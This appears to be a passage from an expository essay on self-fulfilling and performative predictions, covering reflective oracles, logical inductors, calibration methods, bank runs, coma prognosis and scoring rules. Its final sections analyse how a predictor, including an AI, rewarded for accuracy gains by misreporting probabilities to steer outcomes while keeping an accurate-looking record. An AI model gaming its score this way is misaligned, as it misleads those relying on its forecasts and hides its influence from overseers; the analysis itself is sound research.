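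It would be better for the counsellors to randomise. Suppose they help every student with a forecast below 0.45 and none above 0.55, and hold a lottery for those in between, with the chance of help falling steadily from 1 to 0. The reaction function is now continuous. At a forecast of 0.5 the student has an even chance of getting help, so the chance of graduating is half of 0.9 plus half of 0.1, which is 0.5. The oracle can therefore announce a correct forecast without misleading anybody. But this requires the readers to cooperate, and a school may have good reasons not to hand out help by lottery.

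### Questions that sit on a threshold

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomness in a similar way. An oracle here is an imaginary black box that a program can consult, as in the theory of computation, not an AI system. Normally no oracle could answer every question about programs that consult it, because one could write a program that asks the oracle what the program will do and then does the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by answering only whether the probability that a given program outputs 1 is greater than some number q. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random, with any odds.

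A program might ask an oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules permit a coin toss when the probability equals the threshold. A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable odds exist for all programs and all thresholds at once.

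No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct game-playing strategies that are limit-computable, which means a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle, although there may be no way to tell when they have. The players can reason about opponents who are reasoning about them, and some of the strategies approach an equilibrium even when the players don't know the rules of the game.

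A reflective oracle asked whether the student's chance of graduating is greater than 0.5 would toss a fair coin to answer yes or no. This is consistent because the chance of graduating is 0.5 before the toss. Once the counsellors have heard the answer, the chance is 0.1 or 0.9. The rule makes the oracle right about the probability before the toss, but the people who use the answer care about the probability afterwards.

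Logical inductors reach a similar position without tossing coins. A logical inductor, introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016), is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. By definition, if these probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount of money.

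Suppose that each day brings a new statement of the form "today's price of this statement is below 0.8". If the price is clearly below 0.8, the statement is true and traders can profit by buying. If the price is clearly above 0.8, the statement is false and they can profit by selling. A logical inductor therefore learns to set prices closer and closer to 0.8. Each statement is still either true or false, but which one depends on a price difference too small for the traders to exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend can read their exact degree of belief with a brain scanner. The person's belief ends up so close to 80 per cent that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

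A trader that bought whenever the price was below 0.8 and sold otherwise would win every day. The definition excludes this strategy by requiring the size of every trade to vary continuously with the price. The construction needs this requirement to find its prices with Brouwer's theorem.

### Learning to forecast without knowing the reaction

The 1954 papers proved that accurate forecasts exist, but did not show how to find them without already knowing f. Perdomo gives a method that learns from results. Each round brings a new case with known features x, such as a student's past marks. The forecaster announces p, then observes an outcome y between 0 and 1. The outcome may depend on x and p in any way, with any number of jumps. The only restriction is that the forecast can't alter the features, which are already in the past.

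Perdomo judges the forecaster by a collection of tests. Each test c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of features and forecast, and the forecaster passes to within ε if

|average of c(x, p) × (y − p)| ≤ ε.

If c is always 1, this compares the average outcome with the average forecast. If c is 1 for students with poor marks and 0 for everyone else, it makes the same comparison for those students only. The weight c can also depend on the forecast itself. Perdomo calls a forecaster who passes all the tests in the collection performatively multicalibrated.

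The method relies on older work on online calibration, which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent. In each round the forecaster commits to a rule, and the opponent then picks the case and the outcome, knowing what the forecast will be. Some algorithms keep the accumulated error on every test small however the opponent plays. People who react to a forecast are a special case of an opponent who sees it first, and usually a less hostile one. So Perdomo runs such an algorithm for n rounds on real cases, saves the n rules it used, and forecasts each new case with one of them picked at random.

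With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every one of K tests is then at most

R(n)/n + 4√((log K + log(1/δ))/n),

where R(n) is the algorithm's bound on accumulated error. For good algorithms R(n) grows like √n, so the whole expression shrinks like 1/√n, and four times as many rounds halve the error. No method can improve on this rate in general, because even estimating the bias of a coin, which doesn't care what anybody forecasts, takes that many observations. The numbers are not small in practice. For one algorithm that Perdomo discusses, with ten tests and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after ten thousand rounds and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller.

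That algorithm is K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues devised. For each possible forecast p, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one and to forecasts close to p. A positive total means forecasts like p have been too low, and a negative total means they have been too high. If the total is positive or zero at p = 1, the algorithm announces 1. Otherwise, if the total is negative or zero at p = 0, it announces 0. In all other cases, it announces a p at which the total is zero.

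We can follow it through a series of identical students, assuming that the likelier outcome happens each time:

1. There are no past errors, so the total is zero everywhere and the algorithm announces 1. The student gets no help and fails.
2. The only error on record is negative, so the algorithm announces 0. This student gets help and graduates.
3. The two errors balance at 0.5, so the algorithm announces 0.5. The student gets no help and fails.
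4. The total at 0.5 is now negative, so the algorithm announces something lower. The student gets help and graduates.

Over a long run the forecasts gather around 0.5, some on each side, which is roughly the alternation between 0.49 and 0.51.

This also explains why Perdomo does not need the reaction to be continuous. Step 3 applies the crossing argument from the picture of the diagonal to the algorithm's own record of errors, which varies continuously with p because the designer chose weights that do. Earlier results on performative prediction generally required people's reactions to be continuous, which excluded ordinary decisions made at a cut-off.

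The method learns by publishing forecasts and seeing what happens, so its early guesses affect which real students get help. The error rate doesn't reflect this drawback. The method also needs many similar cases, so a school can use it but a newspaper asked about one bank this month can't. Once the forecaster stops learning and draws from the saved rules, the guarantee holds only while people keep reacting as they did before.

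### Which tests the forecaster can pass

An informal summary in the introduction to Perdomo refers at one point to all bounded tests, which would include "was the forecast below 0.5?" The student example shows that no forecaster can pass every test of this kind. One test could count only forecasts below 0.5, and another only forecasts of 0.5 or more. In the example, every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.4, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.4. One of the two groups must contain at least half the forecasts, so the error on that group's test is at least 0.2. Neither more data nor randomising can bring it below that.

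The formal results for K29 require the tests to be continuous in the forecast, so there is no contradiction. A continuous test gives nearly the same weight to forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, so the two errors nearly cancel. The restriction serves the same purpose as the one on traders in a logical inductor's market. Perdomo's general theorem has no explicit continuity condition, but it assumes an algorithm that can pass the chosen tests against any opponent, and no such algorithm exists for the two tests above.

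Continuous tests are enough for many purposes. They include comparisons between groups of students, however sharply the groups are defined, as long as membership depends only on x. Perdomo shows that the method can handle large collections of these tests. But the counsellors decide based on whether the forecast is below 0.5, so the forecaster fails the test that matters most to them. They could notice within a few weeks that students forecast at 0.49 nearly always graduate. Calibration in the everyday sense, where events given a 49 per cent chance happen 49 per cent of the time, is another discontinuous test that the forecaster fails.

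### Passing every continuous test with the worst possible score

Even where these guarantees hold, they may be of little use. Perdomo shows this with two standards from the theory of performative prediction. A predictor is performatively stable if no rival would have had a lower expected penalty on the outcomes that the predictor brought about. It is performatively optimal if no rival has a lower performative risk, which is the expected penalty a predictor receives on the outcomes it brings about itself. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no events and the quadratic penalty, a predictor that passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable. But an example shows that such a predictor can be far from optimal.

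There are no features in the example, and the reaction function is

- f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5,
- f(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

Suppose people's behaviour follows the forecast closely but always ends up slightly nearer the middle, and a jump at 0.5 removes the only point where the forecast and the outcome could have matched. The predictor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce 0.5 or a number slightly above it. The first announcement is too low by 0.01 and the second is too high by 0.01. On any continuous test these errors nearly cancel, and the predictor can pass to any desired precision by moving the second number closer to 0.5.

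Its forecasts are always about 0.5, though, and the event happens about half the time. The forecasts explain none of the variance in the outcomes, so somebody who knew only the overall frequency would do as well. The expected penalty is about 0.25, and no other predictor could do appreciably worse. If the predictor always announced 0, the event would have a chance of 0.01 and the expected penalty would be 0.01. Always announcing 1 would give the same penalty. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer the outcomes as well as match them.

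That conclusion depends on what one wants from a predictor. Every announcement in this example is wrong by exactly 0.01, so announcing 0 or 1 is no more accurate about the true chance than announcing 0.5. The whole improvement in score comes from the second term of the quadratic penalty, which measures how unpredictable the event is. The variance that the calibrated predictor leaves unexplained exists only because people respond to a forecast of 0.5, and a predictor can remove it by making the event almost certain or almost impossible. Perdomo acknowledges that part of the problem is the choice of what to score. If the event is that a patient falls ill, a predictor that always announces 1 gets the best possible score while 99 per cent of its patients fall ill.

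## Self-fulfilling predictions and the choice among several accurate answers

In the bank example, the oracle has to choose between printing 0.1 and 0.9, which are equally accurate but lead to very different outcomes for the bank. Forecasters usually don't face this choice because only one answer is accurate.

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Merton (1948), whose paper *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* imagines another bank, the Last National Bank. It is solvent and flourishing in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency sends some depositors to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and the bank fails. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in a new way that makes it true. His main interest was racial prejudice. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they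 saw them as strikebreakers. Many of the excluded workers had no other job, so they accepted work from employers whose staff were on strike, which the unionists could cite as proof that they had been right.

The technical literature uses the term more loosely. Oesterheld and colleagues call a prediction self-fulfilling if it is a fixed point, whether or not it was false at first and whether or not it changed anything. By this definition, a correct eclipse forecast is self-fulfilling even though it has no effect on the eclipse.

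Neither definition quite fits the bank forecast, because it isn't clear that 0.9 was ever false. The newspaper never claimed to say what would happen without a forecast. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, replaces Merton's "false" with "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are arbitrary in this sense, unlike an eclipse forecast. Biggs also requires that some of the people involved wrongly think the belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so the practice is a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

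### Which answers survive small errors

One might hope that some self-consistent answers are more robust than others, and that this would settle the choice. The slope of f at a self-consistent answer measures how far the real probability moves when the announcement moves slightly. In the bank example the slope at 0.1 is

1 − 1.5 × (0.1 − 0.6) × (0.1 − 0.9) = 0.4,

and the same calculation gives about 1.2 at 0.6 and about 0.6 at 0.9. If the oracle starts with a small error and repeatedly corrects its answer, each correction multiplies the error by roughly the slope. This is why the corrections settle at 0.1 or 0.9 and move away from 0.6. (A negative slope makes the error change sign each time, but it still shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 0.)

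The oracle may also be slightly wrong about the depositors. Suppose it underestimates how nervous they are, so that the chance of a run is 0.01 higher than it calculates, whatever the newspaper prints. A self-consistent answer with slope s then moves by about 0.01/(1 − s).

| Self-consistent answer | Slope | Share of a small error left after three corrections | Answer if depositors are more nervous by 0.01 |
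|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.118 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 184% | 0.557 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 26% | 0.925 |

The middle answer is the boundary between starting guesses that drift down to 0.1 and those that drift up to 0.9. When depositors become more nervous, more guesses drift up, so the middle answer falls.

Larger changes can remove answers. If depositors are calmer by 0.023 at every announcement, the two upper answers disappear and only one of about 0.07 remains. It takes a change of about 0.055 in the other direction to remove the two lower answers and leave only the one where a run is nearly certain. So 0.9 is stable under small errors in the announcement, but a fairly small error about the depositors could mean that it isn't self-consistent.

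This is a good reason to avoid 0.6 if the oracle finds its answer by repeated correction. It isn't a reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.9, since both are stable. 0.1 is more robust than 0.9 only because of the numbers in this example, and at another bank the answer that predicts a run could be the more robust one.

Stability also matters less if the newspaper prints only once. If it prints 0.65 by mistake instead of 0.6, the chance of a run becomes 0.66, so the misprint is off by only 0.01. A slip of the same size at 0.1 would be off by 0.025. In general, the observable error is about |1 − s| times the size of the slip. When the slope s is close to 1, the chance of a run shifts by nearly as much as the forecast, so the observable error is small.

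### Accurate predictions that hide mistakes

King and Mertens, in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that the distinctive problem with self-fulfilling predictions is that they produce errors without error signals, even when the outcome is harmless. Most critics object instead to the harm that a particular prediction caused, as when a credit score pushes somebody into default by making loans more expensive.

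In their main example, police captains receive daily predictions of where crime will be high. Nobody knows that a software bug has made the predictions essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted areas, where they record more crime because more of them are looking. After a month the predictions seem accurate, and she trusts them more. Another captain uses them only to share out the hard patrols fairly among her officers, without changing how many go to each area. She sees that the predictions don't match the crime figures and starts looking for the fault. A captain who sent officers away from the predicted areas would notice too, because her officers would record less crime there than predicted. Only the first captain sees no sign of the error, and if the data scientists train the next version of the software on her crime figures, it will inherit that error.

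The predictions were true, at least for recorded crime. The captain's mistake was to treat the crime rate as something her own patrols didn't affect. King and Mertens call this a process mistake, which they think makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. The data scientists can say they only predicted crime, and the captain can say she only responded to the prediction.

One could object that the bug is to blame and that a proper trial would have exposed it. King and Mertens accept that a control group in which nobody uses the predictions can reveal the problem, but point out that people often need predictions before they can run such a trial. This reply seems even stronger for an oracle than for the police. The police can compare patrols across many neighbourhoods and days, but there is only one bank and one month, and the newspaper can't both print the forecast and withhold it.

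The bank example also differs from theirs in that the oracle knows f and so makes no process mistake, though the depositors make one if they read 0.9 as a report on the bank's finances.

Researchers have only recently begun to treat this as an ethical problem in its own right. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) complain that algorithmic fairness researchers have studied bias and discrimination at length but paid little attention to predictions that influence events. They call for computer scientists and philosophers to work together, and argue that such predictions create new responsibilities for developers, regulators and the organisations that use the predictions.

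### How bad an accurate answer can be

Armstrong, in *Predicting perverse donors*, argues that insisting on accuracy can lead to extreme results even when there is only one accurate answer. A donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks you to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than you predicted, or for nothing if you predicted zero. The only accurate prediction is zero, and you get nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to your prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The results would be the same if the donor added or subtracted a penny, or if the original cheque had been for any other amount. Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction need not have any connection to what would have happened without it. If the range of possible outcomes were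 wider, the only accurate prediction could be of an arbitrarily bad outcome.

The argument needs the outcome to follow the prediction almost pound for pound, which means a slope s of 1. The divisor 1 − s is then zero, so even a tiny push moves the self-consistent answer to the end of the range. If each extra pound predicted added only 60p to the gift, a donor who took off £1 would lower the answer by £2.50. Armstrong also assumes that the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. Without continuity, there may be no accurate prediction, as when a donor adds £1 to the predicted gift but gives nothing to anyone who asks for too much.

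Accepting slightly inaccurate predictions doesn't solve the problem. If an error of £1 is acceptable, every amount from zero to £2,000,000 is acceptable. That range includes the original £1,000,000, but the standard of accuracy gives no reason to choose that amount over the others.

Armstrong doubts that real donors behave like this, and thinks that most self-confirming predictions in practice nudge situations that could already have gone either way. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the AI forecasts zero, the owner may assume that it has foreseen some disaster and close the company. If it forecasts $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either forecast could come true. This example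 is more convincing than the donor one, because it only requires an owner who trusts the AI and tries to work out the reason for its forecast. The danger probably grows with the AI's reputation, since an owner is unlikely to close a company because of a forecast from an AI with a poor record.

### How strong the effect is in practice

How much this matters depends on how steep real reaction functions are, which is hard to learn from ordinary records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) explain why in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A model normally gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features, so the records don't show what would have happened to these people under a different forecast, and the effect of the forecast is mixed up with the effect of the features. The paper proves that researchers can separate the two under certain conditions, for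 example if the forecasts contain some randomness, but only if someone recorded the forecasts.

Some of the best evidence for self-fulfilling predictions comes from schools, because researchers can randomise what teachers believe. In a 1960s experiment, which King and Mertens describe, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make great intellectual gains. They had picked the names, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later these pupils had gained significantly more in IQ than the rest. Biggs reports a pooled analysis of later experiments, in which the effect was 0.32 standard deviations under the most favourable conditions. An effect of that size puts about 63 per cent of the favoured pupils above the median of the others, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The predictions were therefore only modestly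 self-fulfilling. Outside experiments, teachers' expectations also tend to match pupils' earlier results, and the effects seem to fade over the years.

A self-fulfilling prediction has a much larger effect when people believe it more strongly. Biggs compares two kinds of study of placebos, which relieve pain because patients expect them to. In ordinary clinical trials, where patients know they may be getting a placebo, it reduces pain by 0.27 standard deviations. In studies where experimenters tell patients that the placebo is an effective painkiller, it reduces pain by 0.85 standard deviations.

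A public ranking can have a similar effect. In an experiment with a music website, researchers secretly reversed the displayed popularity of the songs partway through. The false ranking partly fulfilled itself, as the least downloaded songs became more popular and the most downloaded became less popular. But its influence on what people liked was limited, and the very best songs gradually climbed back.

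The evidence on banks is weaker than Merton's story would suggest. Runs certainly forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals. In the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended and later reopened looked no different beforehand from those that never had to close. But Biggs finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. In the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, the banks that failed had already been in worse condition than the survivors, and large depositors, who were better informed, tended to stay with the solvent ones. An oracle's forecast might therefore have much more influence on whether a bank suffers a run than on whether it fails. (An oracle with a better record than the large depositors might influence them too.)

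### Predicting who will wake from a coma

The most serious measured case is medical. Many people whose hearts stop and are restarted remain in a coma, and doctors try to judge whether they will recover. If the prognosis is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the prognosis comes true. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* reports that this happens to 40 to 80 per cent of comatose survivors in the United States, and is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest there. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, think that withdrawing treatment can be highly reasonable, but worry that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can find out.

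An accurate prognosis could lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose that half of a group of patients survive with intensive treatment and a fifth survive without it, and that a hospital gives the treatment only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 40 per cent. If a model predicts 50 per cent for these patients, the hospital treats them and half survive. If another model predicts 20 per cent, the hospital withholds the treatment and a fifth survive. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but 30 more patients in every hundred die when the hospital uses the second.

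In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre to estimate how often real prognoses might have been wrong. Of these patients, 1,431 died after doctors withdrew or may have limited treatment, including 564 who died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Nobody knows what continued treatment would have achieved in these 1,431 cases. Three or four experts from a panel of 38 studied each one and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. In 64 per cent of the cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1 per cent or more.

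The rest of the data suggest a smaller problem than that figure does. All the experts put the chance at 1 per cent or more in only 16 per cent of cases, and at 10 per cent or more in only 18 cases. The median estimate was below 1 per cent. But these are opinions rather than observed outcomes, and the experts trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw treatment, so they may share the pessimism that the study was meant to test.

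*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports real outcomes, though for far fewer people. Goetze and colleagues followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third of them had a good outcome a year later. Single warning signs from the first week were sometimes wrong. Of the 29 tested patients who later did well, 5 had lacked normal eye reflexes. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had at least two warning signs, and all of them did badly. Sixteen is a small number, but Goetze and colleagues note that Korean and Italian studies in which self-fulfilment was much less of a concern also found no false alarms from pairs of signs. In the German study, the two-sign test missed more than three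 quarters of the patients who did badly.

So a prognosis based on several signs in the second week is probably very reliable, and most of the danger comes from acting earlier or on less evidence. Doctors often act earlier. In Elmer and colleagues' study, half of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37. A poor prognosis that leads to withdrawal reduces whatever chance of recovery the patient had to almost nothing. It is still unknown how many patients would have recovered if treatment had continued.

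Medical predictions can also defeat themselves. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) discusses a model, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Their risk was low because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had relied on the model and sent them home, more of them would have died than it predicted. Zezulka and Genin consider this less insidious than a self-fulfilling prediction of high risk, because the unexpected deaths would at least have alerted somebody. They add that self-fulfilment isn't bad in itself, since we usually want predictions of low risk to come true, though we want people to act on predictions of high risk and prevent the outcome.

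### Choosing an accurate answer

Even if an oracle chooses the accurate answer with the best consequences, those consequences may not be good. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models people who each decide whether to cooperate, and who succeed if enough of their group cooperates. If success always takes more than one cooperator, predicting that nobody will cooperate is self-fulfilling. In some networks that is the only accurate prediction, although everyone could succeed if the right people cooperated.

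Even when a good answer exists, somebody has to decide what counts as good. Zezulka and Genin object to choosing predictions for their consequences, because a prediction chosen this way expresses the values of whoever chose it and so can't help people who disagree about those values settle their differences. In their example, an employment office predicts who will stay unemployed for long. Some officials want to give the best training to the people at highest risk, and others think this would waste it. Both sides need to know what the training would do for each person, and they can't learn that from a prediction adjusted to suit one side's policy. Likewise, a depositor who reads 0.1 can't tell how much the number reflects the bank's condition and how much somebody's wish to keep the bank open.

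One could reply that the newspaper sacrifices no accuracy by choosing 0.1 over 0.9, and that it could tell its readers both would have been accurate. King and Mertens think that a prediction that works by making itself true is no longer a prediction once everyone understands this. They may be right about the word "prediction", but a fully informed depositor could still have good reason to leave money in the bank after reading 0.1, just as British drivers have good reason to keep left. The forecast would be closer to a public recommendation, and readers could ask who made it and why.

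An oracle can't avoid the decision by leaving it to a procedure that ignores the consequences. Repeated correction, for example, ends at 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the first guess. The engineer who typed in that guess, perhaps thinking it a technical detail, determined whether the bank would probably survive the month.

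## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will report

The newspaper's engineers could reward the predictor for accuracy and let it print whatever earns the best expected score, instead of choosing between 0.1 and 0.9 themselves. A predictor that maximised its score would then print a slightly inaccurate answer, because that scores better than either number.

To see this, turn the quadratic penalty into a score of 1 − 2(y − p)², where y is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't. This ranks answers exactly as the penalty did. With the reaction function from Oesterheld and colleagues, the expected scores are:

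| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The predictor scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the true chance by 0.054 and makes a run more likely than any self-consistent answer would. The predictor knows f, so it can calculate that the true chance will be 0.946, but it would score lower if it announced 0.946.

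Moving the report from 0.9 to 1 lowers the total penalty because it cuts the penalty for unpredictability from 0.09 to 0.051 and adds only about 0.003 for misreporting.

The exact answer depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic rule scores a predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so the penalty is infinite if it says a bank run is certain and the bank survives. Under this rule the best announcement is about 0.973, which makes the true chance of a run about 0.937. The error is smaller, but the predictor still overstates the risk and makes a run more likely than announcing 0.9 would.

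### The predictor's stake in the event

We can find the size of the error with a little calculus. For a fixed announcement p, the expected score is q times the score if the event happens, plus 1 − q times the score if it doesn't, where q is the true probability. Plotted against q, this is a straight line. Its slope, which we call g(p), is the first score minus the second, so we can think of it as the predictor's stake in the event. Under the quadratic score, g(p) = 4p − 2. A predictor that has announced 0.9 therefore scores 1.6 more if there is a run than if there isn't, much as if it had bet on the run.

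Let G(p) be the expected score of announcing p when p is the true probability. The line has height G(p) at q = p, so the expected score at any other q is

G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when reports don't affect the outcome, only an honest report gives the highest expected score. This holds exactly when G is strictly convex and g is its slope. The graph of G then curves upwards throughout, and each report corresponds to a line that touches it at one point. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

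When the announcement influences the event, q becomes f(p), and the expected score is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). Differentiating gives

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

If the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, this must be zero there, so

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error. On the right, f′(p) is how strongly the event responds to a small change in the announcement, g(p) is the stake, and g′(p) is how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows. The error is zero only if the response or the stake is zero. On a grounded question f is constant, so a predictor that maximises its score has no reason to misreport.

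If the slope of f is always between −L and L, the error is at most L times the largest value of |g/g′|. For the quadratic score, g/g′ is p − 0.5, so the error is at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, it is at most about 0.22L. These bounds also cover announcements of 0 and 1. Oesterheld and colleagues' figures for two outcomes are √2 times as large because they measure distance across the probabilities of all the outcomes at once. The same kind of bound holds with more outcomes. The error is therefore small on questions where the oracle has little influence. If L is 0.01, for example, the quadratic score allows an error of at most 0.005.

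The stake is hard to remove, because if it were zero for every announcement, G would be constant and the rule would no longer reward honesty on ordinary questions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that classical proper scoring rules can't in general elicit correct forecasts when forecasts influence outcomes. One of its remedies is to score the predictor on an unbiased estimate of the gap between its forecast and the probabilities the forecast brings about.

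For a yes-or-no event, one such estimate is (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p), where y₁ and y₂ are two independent outcomes that follow the same announcement. Its average is (f(p) − p)², which is zero at every self-consistent answer and does not reward predictability. A school might be able to use this estimate by pairing students who received the same forecast. The newspaper can't, because it observes only one outcome, and the average of any score based on a single outcome is linear in q.

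### One self-consistent answer is not enough

The incentive to announce a false probability remains even when there is only one self-consistent answer, rather than the bank's three. Suppose a concert has a 0.8 chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast, and a published forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way from 0.8 towards the forecast figure. Then f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25p, and 0.8 is the only self-consistent answer. Under the quadratic score, the best announcement is 0.95, which makes the true chance only 0.8375. The predictor's expected score is then 0.7025, compared with 0.68 for announcing 0.8.

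If a forecast moves the chance at least halfway toward the announced value, the best announcement under the quadratic score is always 0 or 1, unless the chance without a forecast is exactly 0.5. For example, if that chance is 0.51 and the forecast moves it halfway, the predictor announces that the concert is certain to sell out, and the true chance becomes 0.755.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent answer is that probability, but under which a different announcement scores better. They start with a case where the event's probability always equals the announcement, so every announcement is accurate. Because G is strictly convex, some announcement scores better than the chosen probability. They then tilt f very slightly,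 so that only the chosen probability is still self-consistent. The scores change very little, so the other announcement still scores better, although it is now inaccurate.

A second theorem addresses whether such cases are rare. It assumes smooth reaction functions drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't concentrate on particular values or slopes. The probability that a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1 is also self-consistent is then zero. For the quadratic score, the error formula shows why, since f would have to be exactly flat at its fixed point or the fixed point would have to be exactly 0.5. The errors may still be small, and the theorem doesn't cover announcements of 0 or 1, which can be perfectly accurate. If announcing a certain run made a run certain, the predictor would earn the highest possible score without any misreporting.

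A predictor can also have a large effect on the world while its error is small. In an example from the appendix of Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, the event's chance f(p) is 0.024 + 0.97p for announcements up to 0.8, and stays at 0.8 above that. The only self-consistent answer is 0.8. But under the quadratic score the best announcement is 0, which gives the event a chance of 0.024. Someone checking the predictor's record would find it very accurate, and would have no reason to suspect that it had made a likely event very unlikely by avoiding the only fully accurate answer.

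### Fining the predictor for misreporting

The concert example follows a model that Chan studied in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). Chan adds an audit, in which the expert may have to pay a fine if someone discovers a misreport. The expected fine grows with the square of the distance between the announcement and the baseline.

In the concert example, adding an expected fine of half the squared distance from the baseline of 0.8 to the ordinary quadratic penalty lowers the best announcement from 0.95 to 0.875. A fine nine times as large lowers it to 0.815. No fine, however large, lowers it to 0.8, and Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper rule in this model unless the baseline is 0, 0.5 or 1. The fine depends on the square of the distance, while the gain from exaggerating is proportional to the distance itself, so the gain exceeds the fine close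 to the baseline.

Chan also models the opposite effect, in which extreme forecasts pull the probability towards 0.5. Some supporters who see a forecast that their candidate is nearly certain to win may stay at home, which makes the result closer. The expert therefore gains by sounding less sure. With a baseline of 0.9 and no audits, the best announcement under the quadratic score is about 0.70, and the candidate's true chance is then about 0.83. The self-consistent answer is about 0.78.

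Chan's solution is to pay the expert a flat fee and rely on the fine alone. The expert then has no stake in the event and does best by reporting the baseline. This works for the concert, where the baseline is also the self-consistent answer, but not for the election, where announcing the baseline of 0.9 lowers the candidate's chance to 0.644. Chan treats any departure from the baseline as manipulation, so by that standard the expert has been honest, even though voters who relied on the forecast would be badly misinformed. Chan acknowledges that it isn't clear what should count as manipulation.

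The auditor also has to know something about the baseline, which is hard to observe once the forecast is public. Chan points out that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true figure, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

### Choosing a different scoring rule

The error depends on g/g′, so a designer could look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues find one for the case of two outcomes. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K for every p, and the error is at most L/K. For L = 1, choosing K = 100 keeps the error within 0.01.

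This rule is hard to use because it penalizes mistakes very unevenly. A small misreport of size d lowers the expected score by about g′(p)d²/2, which grows exponentially with p. With K = 100, the loss from a given misreport is about 17 million times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI trained on such a rule might learn to predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. Using the rule with a human expert would mean paying millions of dollars for predictions near 2/3 and a few cents for those near 1/2.

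Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect to some degree, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. At ordinary levels of precision, though, the minimum imbalance they prove is much smaller than that of their own rule. For L = 1 and probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, the stakes must vary by a factor of at least about 7 if the permitted error is 0.01, and by more than 10²⁰ if it is 0.001. So the theorem doesn't rule out a usable rule that guarantees an error of at most 0.01, but nobody has shown that one exists.

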